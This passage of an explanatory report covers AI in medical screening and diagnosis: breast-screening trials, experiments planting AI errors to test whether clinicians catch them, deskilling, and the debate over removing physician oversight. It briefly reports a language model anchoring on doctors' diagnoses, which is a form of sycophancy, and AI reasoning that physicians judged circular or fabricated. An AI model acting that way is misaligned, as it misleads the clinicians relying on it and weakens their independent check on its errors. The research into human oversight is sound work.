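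The sensitivity result looks stronger than it is. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers to find. Apart from chance, most of the difference must consist of cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening, where earlier detection may be a benefit, and cancers that would never have come to light, where detection is a harm. Results from the next screening round would help separate the two.

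One centre read all the images, using one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, so other programmes might get different results.

### German radiologists who could choose

In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists decided for each examination whether to use AI. The study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, each using either their usual software or an AI viewer from the company Vara. The viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the work list, and its "safety net" warned radiologists when they had just judged a highly suspicious image to be clear.

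For 56% of the women, at least one radiologist used the AI viewer. Each woman's images need two readings, so radiologists appear to have used it for about 40% of readings. That is substantial uptake for an optional tool, but a radiologist had the final say with either viewer, so human control can't explain why radiologists chose one over the other.

Radiologists sometimes turned the AI off for images on which its warnings could have helped, partly for convenience. Some read all the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer, which could list them together for fast reading, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. For part of the study, the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once. Annotations made in one viewer also didn't display properly in another, which was awkward when colleagues met to discuss a suspicious case.

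These choices also made the comparison unfair, because examinations read without AI were more likely to contain cancer. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of about 8%. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists had read the images and whether the software had tagged them "normal", giving most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it. The adjusted rates were 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without, a difference of 17.6%, with a margin of error from 5.7% to 30.8%.

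More than half of the estimated benefit depends on the adjustment. The researchers learned of the problem during the study and had to change their planned analysis. They tested the new method by looking for an effect where none should exist and found almost none, which is reassuring. But radiologists may have chosen a viewer for reasons that neither the tag nor their identities reflect. Some of the authors worked for Vara. In situ cancers accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the researchers have not yet reported interval cancers.

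The safety net provides more direct evidence that AI helped. Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of its 2,233 warnings, and these changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected warnings were correct.

### Adoption in late 2026

Adoption is furthest along in Scandinavia, where it has proceeded region by region. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening. The University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital* reports that Denmark's Capital Region has used AI alongside radiologists since November 2021.

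The UK still relies on two human readers and is running a trial before it decides whether to use AI in screening. NHS England announced in *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* (November 2026) that recruitment had begun in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites. The £10 million EDITH trial will include more than 650,000 women. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups. The first has standard double reading. In the second, AI replaces the second reader and checks for cancers the first reader missed. In the third, as in MASAI, AI determines whether one or two people read the images, though cases with a very high score always go to further human review.

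In the EDITH trial, AI will count as an improvement if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women. The limit on extra recalls is two per 1,000. Interval cancers are the most important outcome, but those results require at least three years of follow-up and will come after the main analysis. The UK could therefore decide on a national rollout without them.

In the Swedish, German and British study protocols, at least one human reads every mammogram. AI already clears some images by itself in diabetic eye screening, but none of these protocols allows that for mammograms, and EDITH will not test it either.

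### What persuaded the programmes

Denmark's Capital Region introduced AI almost two years before MASAI's first results, so the trial can't have influenced that decision. In Sweden, Lund University reported that MASAI had contributed to adoption in several regions before the interval-cancer results were available, so those regions acted on evidence about detection and workload. British officials had the same results and a similar shortage of radiologists, but wanted a trial in their own programme.

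Workload gave programmes a reason to want AI, but it can't explain why they kept one human reader. In MASAI, 76% of the women in the AI group had scores of 7 or below. If nobody had read their images, the number of readings would have fallen by about 81% instead of 44%, so a programme concerned only with labour would leave those images unread.

Two possible explanations remain for why programmes keep the last human reader, which are that they insist on a human decision or that they lack a trial of screening without one. The sources support both. Lång and colleagues write that leaving recall to radiologists is a practical way to meet medical and legal requirements, given the uncertainties about AI reading alone. Sian Taylor-Phillips, who co-leads EDITH, stresses in NHS England's announcement that staff will still make all clinical decisions. But because every programme kept a radiologist,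 nobody can compare adoption with and without one. A successful trial of AI reading alone would help to settle the question, because if programmes still refused to drop the last reader, lack of evidence would not have been the main obstacle.

These programmes did accept less human review, down to one radiologist, at least where evidence suggested that the change was safe. In MASAI, 92% of the women in the AI group had their mammograms read by one radiologist instead of two.

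### What radiologists and screened women say

Harden describes AI as a possible "second pair of eyes", which assumes that a radiologist provides the first. An expert panel concludes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that MASAI confirms a role for AI-supported reading. Neither endorses screening without radiologists. In 2023, Lång said in The Independent's *AI may be able to safely assess breast cancer scans* that the MASAI system needed at least one radiologist in charge of detection.

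Fredrik Strand went further that year, telling the radiology news site AuntMinnie that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads". He was the senior author of ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which AI alone performed about as well as two radiologists, although images with a high enough AI score still went to a meeting of radiologists, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The study is therefore stronger support for letting AI choose which images radiologists discuss than for letting it decide on recall.

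Women have shown little resistance to AI used alongside a radiologist. Only 127 (0.2%) of the first 80,160 women who came for screening in MASAI opted out. This figure measures behaviour rather than stated opinion, but it probably overstates enthusiasm, because women took part unless they objected. Liz O'Riordan, a retired breast surgeon who has had breast cancer, told The Independent in January 2026 that accurate AI reading "can only be a good thing" if it brings faster results and frees radiologists for other work. She was discussing a system that still involves one specialist.

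Women's reactions to screening with no human reader are harder to predict. In the choice experiment by Bracic and colleagues, Americans strongly preferred a visit with a clinician present. But women don't usually meet the radiologist who reads their screening images, so they wouldn't know that AI had replaced the radiologist unless someone told them. EDITH should provide some evidence about objections to AI in general. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women they can opt out and have two experts read their images without AI, and the researchers want to interview women who do so.

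### The case for and against removing the last reader

The argument for removing the radiologist from low-risk examinations is that radiologists find very few cancers in them. In MASAI's first 40,000 AI-supported screenings, radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 women with scores of 7 or below. That is about one cancer per 5,000 women, or one per 100 hours of reading at 50 examinations an hour. It is hard to stay alert for something so rare, especially when the examination is already labelled low-risk. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal", compared with 30 seconds on those with no tag or warning. Normal images are easier to read, so the difference doesn't prove carelessness, but it suggests that the last reader may add little scrutiny.

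Human review also causes false alarms. Radiologists in PRAIM's AI group recalled 1,905 women whose images the software had tagged "normal", and 20 of them had cancer, or about one in 95. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the images tagged normal, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard double reading, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

Those 20 cancers are also the most direct argument against removing the reader from "normal" images. If AI cleared 60% of England's 2.1 million screenings a year with the same results, programmes would miss about 160 cancers that a radiologist would have caught, but would spare about 15,000 women a false alarm. This estimate is rough, because German and English screening differ and some of the missed cancers would be found in time at the next round. Even so, the choice depends on how people weigh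 missed cancers against false alarms, as well as on accuracy. It also depends on what the change is compared with, because AI with no reader for "normal" images may find more cancers than two radiologists do today, yet fewer than AI with a reader for every image.

A better model might reduce missed cancers, but progress has been uneven. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of Transpara on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the figure stayed at about 45%. Radiologists had also missed the interval cancers on the same images, so these cases are weak evidence for keeping a radiologist.

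A stronger objection is that radiologists use information that isn't in the image. Among women in MASAI with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of recalls (114 of 440) followed symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A programme without readers would need another way to act on these reports.

Software can also fail in the same way at every site at once. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM, and a bad update or an unfamiliar X-ray machine could make a model miss one type of tumour everywhere. A radiologist reading every image might notice, but otherwise the first sign could be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later. Checking a random sample of cleared images would help only if the sample were very large. At the rate of missed cancers in MASAI's low-scoring group, a sample of 1,000 would have less than a one-in-five chance of including even one missed cancer.

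Cancer registries provide a slower but much more complete check. They record later diagnoses whether or not a radiologist read the mammogram, so outsiders can count the cancers that AI missed. Few other uses of medical AI have such a record. These records make a trial without the last human reader feasible, if researchers follow the women for long enough and can stop the trial early if too many cancers appear.

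## Experiments on whether doctors catch AI errors

In the hospitals, clinics and screening programmes described so far, clinicians could overrule the software. This protects patients only if clinicians notice when the software is wrong. Routine records rarely show whether they do, because nobody knows at the time which outputs are errors. Researchers therefore plant errors in the software's output and count how many clinicians catch.

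In the basic design, clinicians judge similar cases with no AI, with correct AI advice and with deliberately wrong advice. For example, they might diagnose 75% of cases correctly unaided, 85% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. An AI that is right in 90% of cases would then raise their accuracy to 81.5% (0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 50), but one that is right in 60% would lower it to 71%. Doctors who often follow wrong advice can therefore still be more accurate with the AI than without it, if the advice is rarely wrong.

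### Wrong advice on X-rays and mammograms

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

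When the advice was wrong, 28% of the radiologists rejected it both times and 28% never did, so as a group they got about half of these cases right. The other doctors got about 38% right. Both groups scored roughly 40 percentage points higher when the advice was correct. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but labelling it as AI advice made no significant difference to accuracy, so doctors who say they distrust AI may still follow it.

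Gaube and colleagues conclude that some doctors are consistently susceptible to bad advice, but each doctor received wrong advice on only two cases, which is too few to show this. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting each piece of wrong advice, a quarter would reject both and a quarter would reject neither, which is close to what happened. The study also had no condition without advice, so it cannot rule out that some doctors would have missed the same findings unaided.

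Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether experience protects mammogram readers from being misled by AI errors. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a grade for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

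| Reader's experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI's advice was wrong. However, the AI's 30% error rate was artificially high, and no patient's care depended on the answers. In the MASAI trial, which involved real screening, radiologists often overruled the AI.

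*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also compared readings with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable either way. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition, so it is uncertain whether the false marks really had no effect on very experienced readers.

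Doctors who read an image correctly can still make the wrong decision. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists who had graded a breast image correctly still changed the patient's management to match a wrong AI estimate 19.4% of the time. Checking only the recorded grades would not have revealed these mistakes.

Doctors can also give AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history made them more accurate, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists underweighted the AI's predictions relative to their own judgment and treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same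 image. The researchers conclude that, unless doctors can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have one assist the other.

### Explanations and citations

Clinicians have asked for explanations since the 1980s, and an explanation should in principle expose bad reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this on 457 US hospital clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Unaided, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with the image. The image reduced the harm by about 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews research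 on doctors working with AI, cites the study as evidence that visual explanations do not eliminate the harm from biased advice.

Explanations add little in ordinary use either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and an explanatory heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

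A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's answer, but not why the model reached it. Language models can give reasons and cite sources, which a doctor can check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with citations and let them revise their own. The physicians also had to say whether each citation supported the AI's answer.

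Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but doctors were more easily swayed by the AI when they thought a citation supported its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. When the doctor was wrong and the AI right, doctors adopted the AI's answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% if they didn't. When the doctor was right and the AI wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if no citation seemed to support the AI, but only 35% (8 of 23 cases) if one did.

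Checking the sources was still worthwhile, because the AI was right more often when its citations supported its answer. But in a minority of cases, a real source appears to support a wrong conclusion, and a doctor who checks the citation carefully may still be misled.

Seeing an AI's reasoning may help doctors catch its errors when the flaws in that reasoning are obvious. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians rejected an AI's reasoning as circular or fabricated in 50 cases, and in 49 of them they also did not rank its final answer first.

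### Language models that sometimes err

The early trials of language models mostly tested whether doctors could benefit from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that doctors using GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for doctors using conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a 2025 follow-up on managing patients' care, doctors scored 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, but those using GPT-4 took longer. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

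These results no longer reflect what AI can do, because GPT-4 is several generations old. Later models have done better against doctors. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports a study of 76 real emergency cases in which OpenAI's o1-preview, itself no longer a recent model, reached the exact or a very close diagnosis 67% of the time. The two senior doctors tested against it did so 55% and 50% of the time.

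Doctors' failure to benefit from GPT-4 may have been partly due to how the tool was designed. *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the same cases with a customised version that compared its analysis with the doctor's, listed their disagreements and critiqued each diagnosis. Among 70 US physicians, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered before seeing it scored 82%. The comparison score with conventional resources was 75%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly better than either group.

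The gain for doctors who answered first may be slightly inflated, because they were compared with their own earlier answers and a second look at a case can help even without AI. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial shows more about how doctors use good advice than about how they resist bad advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a mid-2025 experiment in which researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases and the option of consulting GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This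 is an average over all six cases, so if the correct recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the three cases with errors was about 28 points.

Every participant had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They were free to ignore the AI, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Training and the freedom to ignore the AI were not enough to prevent harm, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the harm.

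### How a doctor can lower the AI's accuracy

A doctor who reviews an AI's answers improves on them only if her overrides correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and the doctor overrides it in 15. If five overrides fix an error and ten replace a right answer with a wrong one, 85 of the final answers are correct. A net loss is harder to avoid when the AI is more accurate. If the AI is right in 97 cases and the doctor overrides 15, she can fix at most three errors and will replace at least 12 right answers with wrong ones, so at most 88 of the final answers are correct.

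The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues provides a real example. Their published counts make it possible to sort all 736 decisions by who was right at first:

| Before the doctor saw the AI's answer | Decisions | Correct after the doctor saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor and AI both right | 473 | 467 |
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 171 | 110 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Doctor and AI both wrong | 44 | 0 |
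| Total | 736 | 608 |

The AI alone was right in 644 decisions (87.5%). Doctors did better with it than without it, but worse than if they had always accepted its answer. They made the right decision in 31 cases where the AI was wrong, but did not accept its correct answer in 61. When the AI and the doctors' own judgment differed in correctness, doctors chose correctly about 64% of the time, whichever was right. They still did worse than the AI because there were more than three times as many cases in which the AI was right and they were wrong without it as cases of the reverse.

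Someone who always knew whether to believe the doctor or the AI would have scored 94% (692 of 736). The doctors therefore had useful knowledge that the AI lacked, but couldn't reliably tell when it applied.

Counting every decision equally may understate the value of a doctor's review. A doctor who changes ten correct AI answers to wrong ones, without harming anyone, and stops one fatal prescription may have lowered accuracy but made care safer. This benefit doesn't show up in studies that report only the share of correct diagnoses.

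### Tasks where the pair does better

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung samples with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, or 2.3%. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 readings, 12 of which met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. Accuracy improved more often than it fell. Harm was rare partly because the AI was seldom wrong, whereas researchers in the mammogram experiment had made the AI's answers wrong in 30% of the later cases.

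That trial compares assisted pathologists with unassisted ones, which is a lower standard than requiring the doctor and AI together to outperform each alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. In those experiments, combining people with AI improved results where the people were better than the AI, but worsened them where the AI was better. In an analysis of 52 clinical studies, described by Hindustan Times, giving clinicians AI improved results by an average of seven percentage points, but most clinician-AI teams did not outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

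The same study can find that doctors perform better with AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone. Whether doctors improve on the AI alone can change when a hospital updates its software, even if its doctors are as good as before.

### Deskilling

A reviewer needs the skill to do the task unaided, and regular use of AI may erode it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

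The design is clever because it measures what doctors can do when the AI is off, but it doesn't prove that they lost skill. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies, and the margin of error puts the fall between about 1.5 and 10.5 points. The two periods had different patients, and the researchers did not randomly assign centres to introduce AI. Doctors used to the AI's prompts might also have become less attentive without them, a habit they could reverse quickly. The doctors were all experienced, so the study can't show whether trainees who start with AI learn the skill.

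The American College of Physicians treats deskilling as an ethical issue as well as an educational one. A 2026 paper from the college, summarised by epocrates, a reference service for doctors, argues that deskilling harms patients when a system makes an error that the physician can no longer catch. The American Medical Association's framework calls for training and education to support clinical judgement as technology takes over more information processing.

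A hospital that wants to act on these principles could measure the problem as the Polish team did, by keeping some examinations free of AI and tracking each doctor's results. Patients in those examinations would go without the AI's help. Testing doctors on stored cases would avoid this, although a doctor may concentrate harder in a test than at the end of a long shift.

Deskilling can count for or against human review. If doctors' skills fade as they use AI, a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the AI's errors must spend money to maintain those skills. Otherwise, the AI alone will gradually perform better relative to a doctor and AI working together, even if the software doesn't improve.

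### The argument for removing the doctor

The JAMA viewpoint that predicts better care from AI alone appeared in August 2026 as *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist, Abe Baker-Butler, the health-AI executive Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla. Medical Economics sets out their case, which runs roughly as follows:

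1. AI already matches or beats doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also beats the two together, as in the analysis of 106 experiments.
3. People tend to distrust algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate, and experts do so most. Deskilling will make doctors' corrections worse still.
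4. Keeping doctors in the loop to correct errors is therefore likely to worsen care, and AI could be ready to work alone in some, perhaps many, clinical workflows by 2030.

To support the first step, the authors cite a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. They also cite a randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The insulin trial is stronger evidence because it involved real treatment, but it compared AI with standard care, so it can't show whether a reviewing doctor would have made the AI's dosing worse.

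The second step depends on how doctors take part. An average over 106 experiments, most of which may have come from outside medicine, doesn't cover every possible arrangement. The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that doctors still matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including some that focused on cases with atypical features.

Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, which his son Neal runs. The experiments they cite are mostly other people's work, so readers can judge the argument without trusting them to be neutral. The argument's second step also fits the dermatology figures above.

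### Accountability, unusual patients and patients' values

In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026), who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when it has a curated set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But patients don't arrive with curated facts, and Wachter cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when lay people described the case than when it received a prepared summary.

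Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the lay people in that study were relaying someone else's symptoms, and that one described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache". They prefer a study of 461 real visits in which AI questioned patients online and then recommended treatment. Doctors saw the same patients and had access to the AI's recommendations, but their own recommendations were worse.

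That study is closer to practice, but Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that it covered mainly simple respiratory and urinary complaints and that the doctors who judged the recommendations weren't blinded. The AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation in 21% of cases. Such a system still needs doctors to treat the patients it can't advise on, but not to approve its advice for the other 79%.

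Wachter also objects that doctors do more than choose diagnoses and treatments. He compares them to doormen, who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived because they also collected parcels and listened to complaints, as TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* explains. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a less accurate doctor in charge might kill someone, unlike keeping a doorman. Both sides could be right, since a doctor could break bad news and help a patient choose without having a veto over the diagnosis.

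Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who worked on the GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues, defend a larger role for doctors. In a commentary described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they argue that real patients often differ from trial patients because they have several diseases, difficult circumstances or unusual goals. Good care may then require a doctor to depart from the technically correct answer, and someone must be accountable for that decision.

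One weakness of the experiments is that a doctor who rejects standard treatment because a frail patient wouldn't want it may lose marks in a written test, even if the decision would be right in the clinic. This possibility doesn't show that most overrides are made for such reasons. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, experts judged most of the clinicians' decisions about the AI's red warnings unjustified, though the experts also worked from written records.

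The argument about patients' values applies most clearly when a patient must choose between risks, such as surgery that might cure her or a gentler treatment that offers less hope. Even a perfectly accurate forecast can't settle which risk she should take. But an AI could explain the options and let her decide according to her values, so the argument is more a reason to keep the patient in control than to have a doctor approve every output.

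The accountability argument for human oversight is harder to dismiss, since it doesn't depend on doctors being more accurate. Parsons and Rodman say that clinicians own a decision only if they still reason about it, so nominal review doesn't count. In *Clinician in the loop* (2026), Toro-Tobon objects that the usual arrangement shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. An endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is harmless but sees an AI flag it as suspicious must either order a possibly needless biopsy or document a refusal that could later be used against her. The legal scholar Michelle Mello asks whether it is fair to blame a doctor for trusting an AI that was right the last 20 times, a question Wachter recounts in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026). The law could instead make the hospital or developer liable, which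 would give patients someone to hold responsible without requiring a doctor to catch every error.

EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that 99% of respondents to a survey by Sermo, an online network for physicians, said physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. This is evidence about acceptance, not about whether physicians' authority reduces errors.

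In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that better performance on measurable tasks often fails to produce better outcomes, and he calls for comparisons in real care. His objection also applies to human review, since catching errors in a written test doesn't prove that patients end up healthier. An essay co-written by Vinod Khosla and published by Khosla Ventures urges experiments that put AI in control. A trial that randomly assigned patients to AI with or without a doctor's approval, and followed their health, would meet both requests.

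### Designs that could make review effective

The most popular proposal is for doctors to judge a case before they see the AI's advice. This should prevent the advice from pulling their judgement towards it (anchoring), and it leaves a record of what they thought independently. Mock jurors also took a more favourable view of a radiologist who had read the scan first.

The trial by Everett and colleagues gives little support for having doctors answer before seeing the AI's output as a way to improve accuracy. Doctors who answered first scored 82% overall, compared with 85% for those who saw the AI first, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was statistically significant. Since the AI was usually right, being anchored to it may have helped. Answering first might do better in a trial with planted errors.

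Everett and colleagues also found that the AI could anchor on the doctor's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI answered first. A hospital could avoid this by running the AI before it receives the doctor's answer and hiding the result until the doctor has committed to an answer. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* also suggests recording both judgements before either side sees the other's, but describes its proposals as untested.

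About 95% of doctors in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, so a hospital could choose between the two sequences on safety grounds with little risk that doctors would reject the tool.

Another option is to give advice only on request, which Gaube and colleagues suggested might reduce overreliance. However, the doctors in Pakistan could choose whether to consult GPT-4o, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores considerably. Penda also found that advice reached fewer patients when its clinicians had to press a button to get it.

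There is better evidence for warnings about the AI's reliability. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9).

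The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to spot. When a model makes an error of its own, perhaps because the medical literature is misleading, models trained on similar text may make the same error and show a green light. The method needs testing on naturally occurring errors.

Gaube and colleagues also suggest training doctors on a library of test cases that shows a system's strengths and weaknesses. A hospital could go further and mix cases with known errors into simulated review sessions, then record how many each doctor catches. This would give outsiders direct evidence of whether review works, but measuring one doctor takes many cases. If a doctor catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. If she catches 50 of 100, the range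 narrows to 40% to 60%.

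## Diabetic eye screening without a doctor reading the image

In 2018, the FDA authorised software that diagnoses a diabetic eye disease from photographs that no doctor has to read. Breast screening programmes, by contrast, have kept at least one radiologist reading every mammogram, even though reviewing doctors often miss an AI's errors.

### Why patients miss eye examinations

Diabetic retinopathy develops when high blood sugar damages the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. It is the leading cause of blindness among working-age American adults, according to Healthcare Innovation's *FDA permits marketing of artificial intelligence-based device* (2018). More than a quarter of Americans with diabetes have it, according to the American College of Physicians' *More than a quarter of diabetes patients have diabetic retinopathy, study estimates* (2023).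 Treatment works best early, often before the patient notices symptoms, so guidelines recommend regular eye examinations.

Fewer than half of patients with diabetes kept to the recommended schedule of eye examinations in research cited by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, and that share had not risen in 15 years. The examination usually requires a separate appointment with an eye specialist. Some patients struggle to arrange one, some don't realise they need regular tests, and some are anxious about the result.

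A country can solve much of this problem with human readers. England, unlike the United States, has a national programme that photographs the eyes of about 2.2 million people a year, and up to three trained graders examine the images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that 82.7% of eligible people took part in 2017–18, and that by 2009–10 diabetic retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults in England.

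### A diagnosis in the primary-care clinic

The software authorised in 2018 was IDx-DR, which its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has renamed LumineticsCore. It brings the examination to the clinic where the patient already goes for diabetes care. In its main trial, it worked like this:

1. A member of staff photographed each eye twice with a retinal camera.
2. The software checked within seconds whether the images were good enough. If they weren't, the operator tried again. After three failed attempts, the operator used drops to widen the patient's pupils and tried up to three more times.
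3. Separate detectors searched the images for signs of the disease, such as bleeding and tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another algorithm combined their outputs into one result.

In routine use, the software either reports more than mild retinopathy and recommends referral to an eye professional, or reports a negative result and recommends another test in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). The threshold is "more than mild" because people with mild disease need only yearly checks.

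The clinic's doctor still gives the patient the result. But Abràmoff and colleagues note that primary-care doctors may not feel comfortable evaluating a retina themselves, so this step is not a review of each case, and the system counts as autonomous.

### The trial behind the 2018 authorisation

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary-care sites between January and July 2017. The camera operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. After the AI test, a certified photographer used different equipment to take wider, three-dimensional images and a scan of retinal thickness. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without knowing the AI's result. The trial could compare the two for 819 people:

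| | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI result positive | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| AI result negative | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The sensitivity was 87.4% and the specificity 89.5%. The researchers had recruited extra patients with high blood sugar to get enough cases, and adjusting for this changed the figures to 87.2% and 90.7%. About 73% of people with a positive result had the disease, but the share would be about half in a clinic where only one patient in ten had it.

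Of the people the software cleared, 25 (about one in 23) had more than mild disease. The software flagged all 16 cases of the most advanced form, in which fragile new blood vessels grow. It missed three of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina, which can threaten sight.

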